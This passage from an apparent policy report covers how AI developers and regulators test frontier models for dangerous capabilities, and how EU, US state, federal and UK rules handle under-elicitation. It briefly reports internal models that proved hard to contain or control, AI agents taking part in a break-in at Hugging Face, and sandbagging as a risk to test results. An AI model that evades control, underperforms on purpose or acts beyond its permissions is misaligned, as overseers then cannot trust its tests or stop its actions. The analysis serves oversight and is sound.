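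OpenAI responded more cautiously to a similar uncertainty. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are now rated Critical for cyber, while only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so finding more cyber ability would not raise either model's rating, and the decision to release them depends mainly on the safeguards.

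OpenAI's use of an outside biology tester shows that a short review can help strengthen a model's safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, though the full production version always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every such request, even without the filters.

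SecureBio found that the updated versions did better on some biology tests and worse on others, with no clear jump in ability. But it received them on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. A week is enough time to run benchmarks and find a gap in the safeguards, but not to develop much scaffolding or run a long trial with novices.

### Examiners inside the companies

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before release and had to rely on what the developer told them for much of their other information, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In autumn 2026, both companies began letting some outsiders work more closely with them.

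Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

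Anthropic's arrangement gives METR broader access. OpenAI's involves more organisations, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem. But an agreed scope can leave out an important question, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar limit.

An examiner with employee-like access could investigate questions about elicitation that a system card seldom settles. They could read the failed runs, compare the test scaffold with the tools staff use every day, ask which promising techniques the team had no time to try, and find out whether anyone inside the company had already got a better result. These arrangements should be judged mainly by whether examiners can publish a finding that embarrasses the company in time to affect a release.

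Anthropic now allows more outside review than its policy requires. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, whatever the reviewers conclude.

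### Models that stay inside

Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, so readers learn little from them about stronger unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. It also reported that these models are far stronger than the public ones, and that both companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

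OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this last point, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

Staff who work with a model every day may notice abilities that a formal test missed, especially on long tasks. A company could collect examples of tasks the model completed at work but had failed in testing, and add them to the next test. However, "many employees" is too vague to be a measurement, and the public can't compare the employees' fears with test results.

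Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. A jump in cyber or biological ability alone doesn't trigger this requirement, even though someone could steal an unreleased model and misuse it. OpenAI's framework also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier.

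### The case for imperfect tests

Developers argue that nobody can promise to find everything a model can do, and the evidence supports them. New elicitation techniques keep appearing, performance is often still rising at the largest budget tested, and forecasts of the next gain have been badly wrong. A company that promised complete elicitation would therefore either break its promise or never release anything. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that estimating the effect of future enhancements was "very difficult given the state of research today".

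Detailed promises can also make tests worse. Anthropic's teams missed the old deadline by three days because they were improving their elicitation, and penalizing them for the delay would have encouraged a quicker, weaker test. Some details of a dangerous capability test have to stay secret, since a good scaffold for finding software flaws is useful to attackers.

The developers' best response to this uncertainty is to add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. This makes an imperfect test much less dangerous, because a doubtful result leads to more protection. But developers still have to try seriously to find the ability, because after a weak test they may see no reason for doubt.

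A developer can still report how hard it tried. It can publish the token budget, describe the scaffold in general terms, and name any well-known techniques it left out. It can also set the score that would change its decision before testing, and let an outside examiner hold that number if publishing it would help attackers. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed missing techniques and a missing buffer without giving attackers anything useful, and every system card could include a similar list.

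## What governments require, and what their rules miss

Anthropic could drop its testing rules in 2026 because they were its own, an option companies don't have with laws. But lawmakers have to decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested those models, and most have based that decision on the amount of computation used in training.

### Why laws count training compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

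An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter explains the appeal of using training compute as a trigger for extra duties. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. A test score would be a poor trigger because a developer could avoid those duties by testing its model poorly.

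But training compute leaves out everything people add later. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek developed it from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

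6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Later training added to the total, though probably not enough to reach the threshold. Google hasn't published a figure for Gemini 3, but it is almost certainly above the threshold. So a model that probably falls outside the presumption can match one that falls within it, at least on some tasks, for about twice the tokens. This shows that an attacker may not need a model covered by the presumption, though it doesn't show that the two models have the same limit, because Gemini 3's users could buy more tokens too.

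Epoch AI argues that training compute is becoming a worse measure of a model's capability. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Then OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% to its training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

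Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, creates another gap. The small model gains much of the large model's ability, but regulators typically count only the compute used to train the small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

Epoch AI doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon training compute as a measure. Regulators can use it to choose which models to test more closely, even if it can't predict what those models can do, and the most capable new models will probably still come from the largest training runs. This argument holds if the chosen models are then tested, and if someone also monitors models below the compute threshold.

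The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations may also soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's rules for these models say they expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 developers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Raising it would reduce that number but exempt stronger models, which can make better use of scaffolds and large token budgets. The chairs also suggest thresholds based on capability. Regulators could combine the two by using compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide what the developer must do next.

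### What the EU Code asks of testers

The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing, but its list of duties doesn't mention elicitation. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

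Signatories must test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario and match how people are expected to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools already built around similar models.

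The Code is unusually specific about what test teams need. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests and applies the same standard to outside evaluators. SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 working days from first access to final report. A regulator could reasonably ask about the shorter period, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example and OpenAI's own teams may have had longer.

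Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", possible under-elicitation, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, but a developer whose earlier tests greatly underestimated its models could hardly justify a small one under this wording.

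The Code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyber, the top level in its public framework. It would therefore need to define a higher level, unless the framework it gives the EU already has one.

After release, developers have to keep gathering information about what the model can do. The Code's examples include watching public leaderboards, software repositories, forums and known malware. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and, in most cases, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing what they find.

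Before release, developers send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies releasing the model and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, and advances in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities haven't changed.

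CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". On elicitation, the chapter requires much more than Anthropic's current policy, though Anthropic has also taken on the Code's duties by signing it. Outsiders will struggle to check whether Anthropic meets those duties, because developers can send the full Model Report to the AI Office privately.

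The Code's main weakness is that its key terms are open to interpretation. It doesn't define which misuse actors are relevant, how large a token budget has to be, or when a change is "material". Two developers could test the same model, one with 2.5 million tokens and the other with 50 million, and both could call their methods state of the art. The AI Office could settle many of these disputes by publishing guidance on budgets and asking developers to report results at several budget levels.

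### What became enforceable in August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these parts of the AI Act since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

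These powers enforce the Act, not the Code, so a developer that ignores the Code's elicitation rules breaks the law only if its own method falls short of what the Act requires.

The European Commission says its first choice will still be "technical compliance dialogues", the talks it has held with developers since 2025, and that it may use its new powers if they aren't enough. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's new powers.

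A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). But advisers can't replace a full-time team that builds scaffolds and reads failed runs.

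The Hugging Face break-in showed that the EU might know little about such incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting their own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, and decide whether a modified model needs new disclosures. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. All covered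 developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

California's SB 53 sets no standard for elicitation. It does not require a minimum token budget, fine-tuning or a safety margin, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak test. The law does make large developers follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a vague framework gives the state little to enforce. A company that replaces a required fine-tuning test in its framework with a promise of "significant effort" also reduces its legal exposure.

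New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to covering non-model gains. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Later amendments rewrote the act to resemble California's law, which has no equivalent requirement.

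Congress could still override some state laws. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026 would do so temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but Congress remained deadlocked in late September.

### A federal standard that nobody can read

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary throughout, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing or approval requirement.

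Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also refused to say who had seen the document, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

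There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and the NSA could test a model with its own undisclosed software flaws, an asset gain that no company can reproduce. Public tests are also going out of date quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the co-founder of a security company whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

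The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the token budget, the type of scaffold and the rules for retesting. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a model missed the threshold because it was too weak or because the testers stopped too early. The order sets no requirements for elicitation or for retesting after release. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

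The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would take some extra time, but it would provide the second team that a careful elicitation test needs.

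In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It calls for independent audits and internal controls to monitor what models can do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

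### What government testers can do with a finding

The UK's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release and with safeguards switched off. It aims to evaluate models "at the upper limit of their abilities", which is closer to measuring the most a model can do than the EU Code's approach, which focuses on particular misuse actors. AISI publishes many of its results, and the UK's cyber security agency has used them to advise organisations on their defences.

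AISI can't delay a release. The UK Government announced in 2024 that it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, but a year later the EU's drafting chairs noted that AISI still had no regulation to enforce. They praised AISI for using high pay and headhunting to hire leading researchers, and urged the EU to do the same.

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. Under the June order, Commerce has only a consulting role in designing the cyber tests. Developers may add safeguards in response to either institute's findings, but neither institute can order them to.

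| Rules | Models covered | Elicitation | Margin and retesting | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Match relevant misuse actors and expected use | Margin of no fixed size; top models reviewed at least every six months, with exceptions | AI Office can order safeguards, fine the developer or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | No standard | Whatever the developer's framework promises | State can seek fines for breaking the law or the framework |
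| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | No standard | Similar to California | State can seek fines |
| US executive order | Those the NSA places above a classified cyber threshold | None in the order; framework unpublished | None in the order; framework unpublished | No power to block a release |
| UK testing by AISI | Those developers agree to share | AISI's own protocol | AISI's choice | No power to block a release |

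The EU has the strongest powers, but AISI has publicly demonstrated more experience in testing frontier models. The EU's AI Office could use some of that experience without hiring more people first, by adopting AISI's published methods and asking developers for capability curves. Running a standard set of cyber tasks costs a few thousand dollars per model, so compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

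### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues want governments to regulate the systems, organisations, agents and cloud services around AI models, as well as the models themselves. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind. Google would benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to their customers, but it would also face new duties as a cloud provider.

Rules for systems would give some safety duties to whoever builds a product far more capable than the model inside it. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products add nothing dangerous and that regulators would struggle to find the few that do. Regulators could narrow the search by requiring tests only when a builder advertises or discovers a large gain in a sensitive area such as hacking. Poetiq would have been easy to find because it publicised its results. But a criminal group wouldn't publicise its results,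 and a scaffold that volunteers publish as free code may have no company responsible for it.

Rules for organisations cover reporting channels, safety committees and who has the authority to stop a test, among other things. The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for such rules, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June and let the run continue. A company could also require an extra review before it gives a model much more inference compute or a new scaffold. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can become box-ticking, that licensing could protect large companies from competitors, and that these measures do little about open-weight models. Box-ticking is manageable if inspectors examine decisions and failed runs as well as policies.

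Rules for agents would limit what they can access, give each one an identity, and control how they communicate. Regulators would also need tests of agents working in groups. Stricter limits on the shared package service might have stopped the July break-in. Identity tags wouldn't have stopped it, but they would have made it easier to investigate.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual computing patterns. This proposal faces the most serious objections of any. Checking customers' identities may conflict with privacy rules, scanning confidential work may require technology that isn't ready, and monitoring on the necessary scale may be neither legal nor affordable.

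Computing patterns alone are also a weak signal. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's hardest network cost about $50, which wouldn't stand out on a cloud company's bill. Tens of thousands of agents running for days would stand out more, but so would many legitimate projects.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's million customers are misusing AI, and a detector flags 99% of them along with 1% of everyone else. The detector produces 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the company investigates only when a second, independent detector with the same accuracy agrees, it gets 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Goemans and colleagues also think the methods look most promising in combination. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real signals overlap and the detectors would share some errors. Someone running an open-weight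 model on their own machines would avoid the system.

Goemans and colleagues argue that governments should prepare before rules for models have clearly failed, although critics could say that these ideas are premature and would spread limited resources too thinly. The case for preparing early is strongest for measures that help whatever caused the danger. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences without knowing which model, scaffold or database the customer used. Governments need much more evidence before they make cloud monitoring compulsory.

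### When a third party's scaffold creates the danger

Suppose a developer's threshold is 60% on a set of dangerous hacking tasks, and its closed model scores 35% after careful testing. Six months later, a start-up builds a scaffold that raises the score to 65% and sells it to security teams. An attacker buys access and uses it to break into a hospital's network.

The attacker has committed a crime, and the US order directs prosecutors to give such cases priority. Responsibility for the gain itself is less clear. Under the EU Code, the developer had to test with the kinds of scaffold it knew people were using or planning to use. If no scaffold like the start-up's existed, the developer may have done everything required at release. Once it learns of the new scaffold, it has to reassess the model and, if the risk is no longer acceptable, act on it, for example by restricting the start-up's access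 or adding safeguards. A developer that had published the weights would have far fewer options.

The start-up largely escapes the rules for models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold uses no training compute. California's law wouldn't cover the start-up either, unless it also trained a frontier model. Negligence or product liability law might apply, but a court would probably decide that only after the harm had occurred.

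No court has yet settled how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and another company that builds a scaffold for it. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in argue that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. But OpenAI built the models and ran the agents itself, so the case may do little to settle that question.

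Goemans and colleagues argue that when a product is significantly more capable than its underlying model, the product's provider is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. That seems fair, since the start-up knew about the gain first and could have tested for it before selling the product. The developer should remain responsible for gains it could have foreseen and for acting once it learns of others. The start-up needs to see the scaffold, token budget and results from the developer's tests to know when its product has gone beyond them. A law that gives duties to system builders should also require developers to share that information with them, in confidence where publishing it would help attackers.
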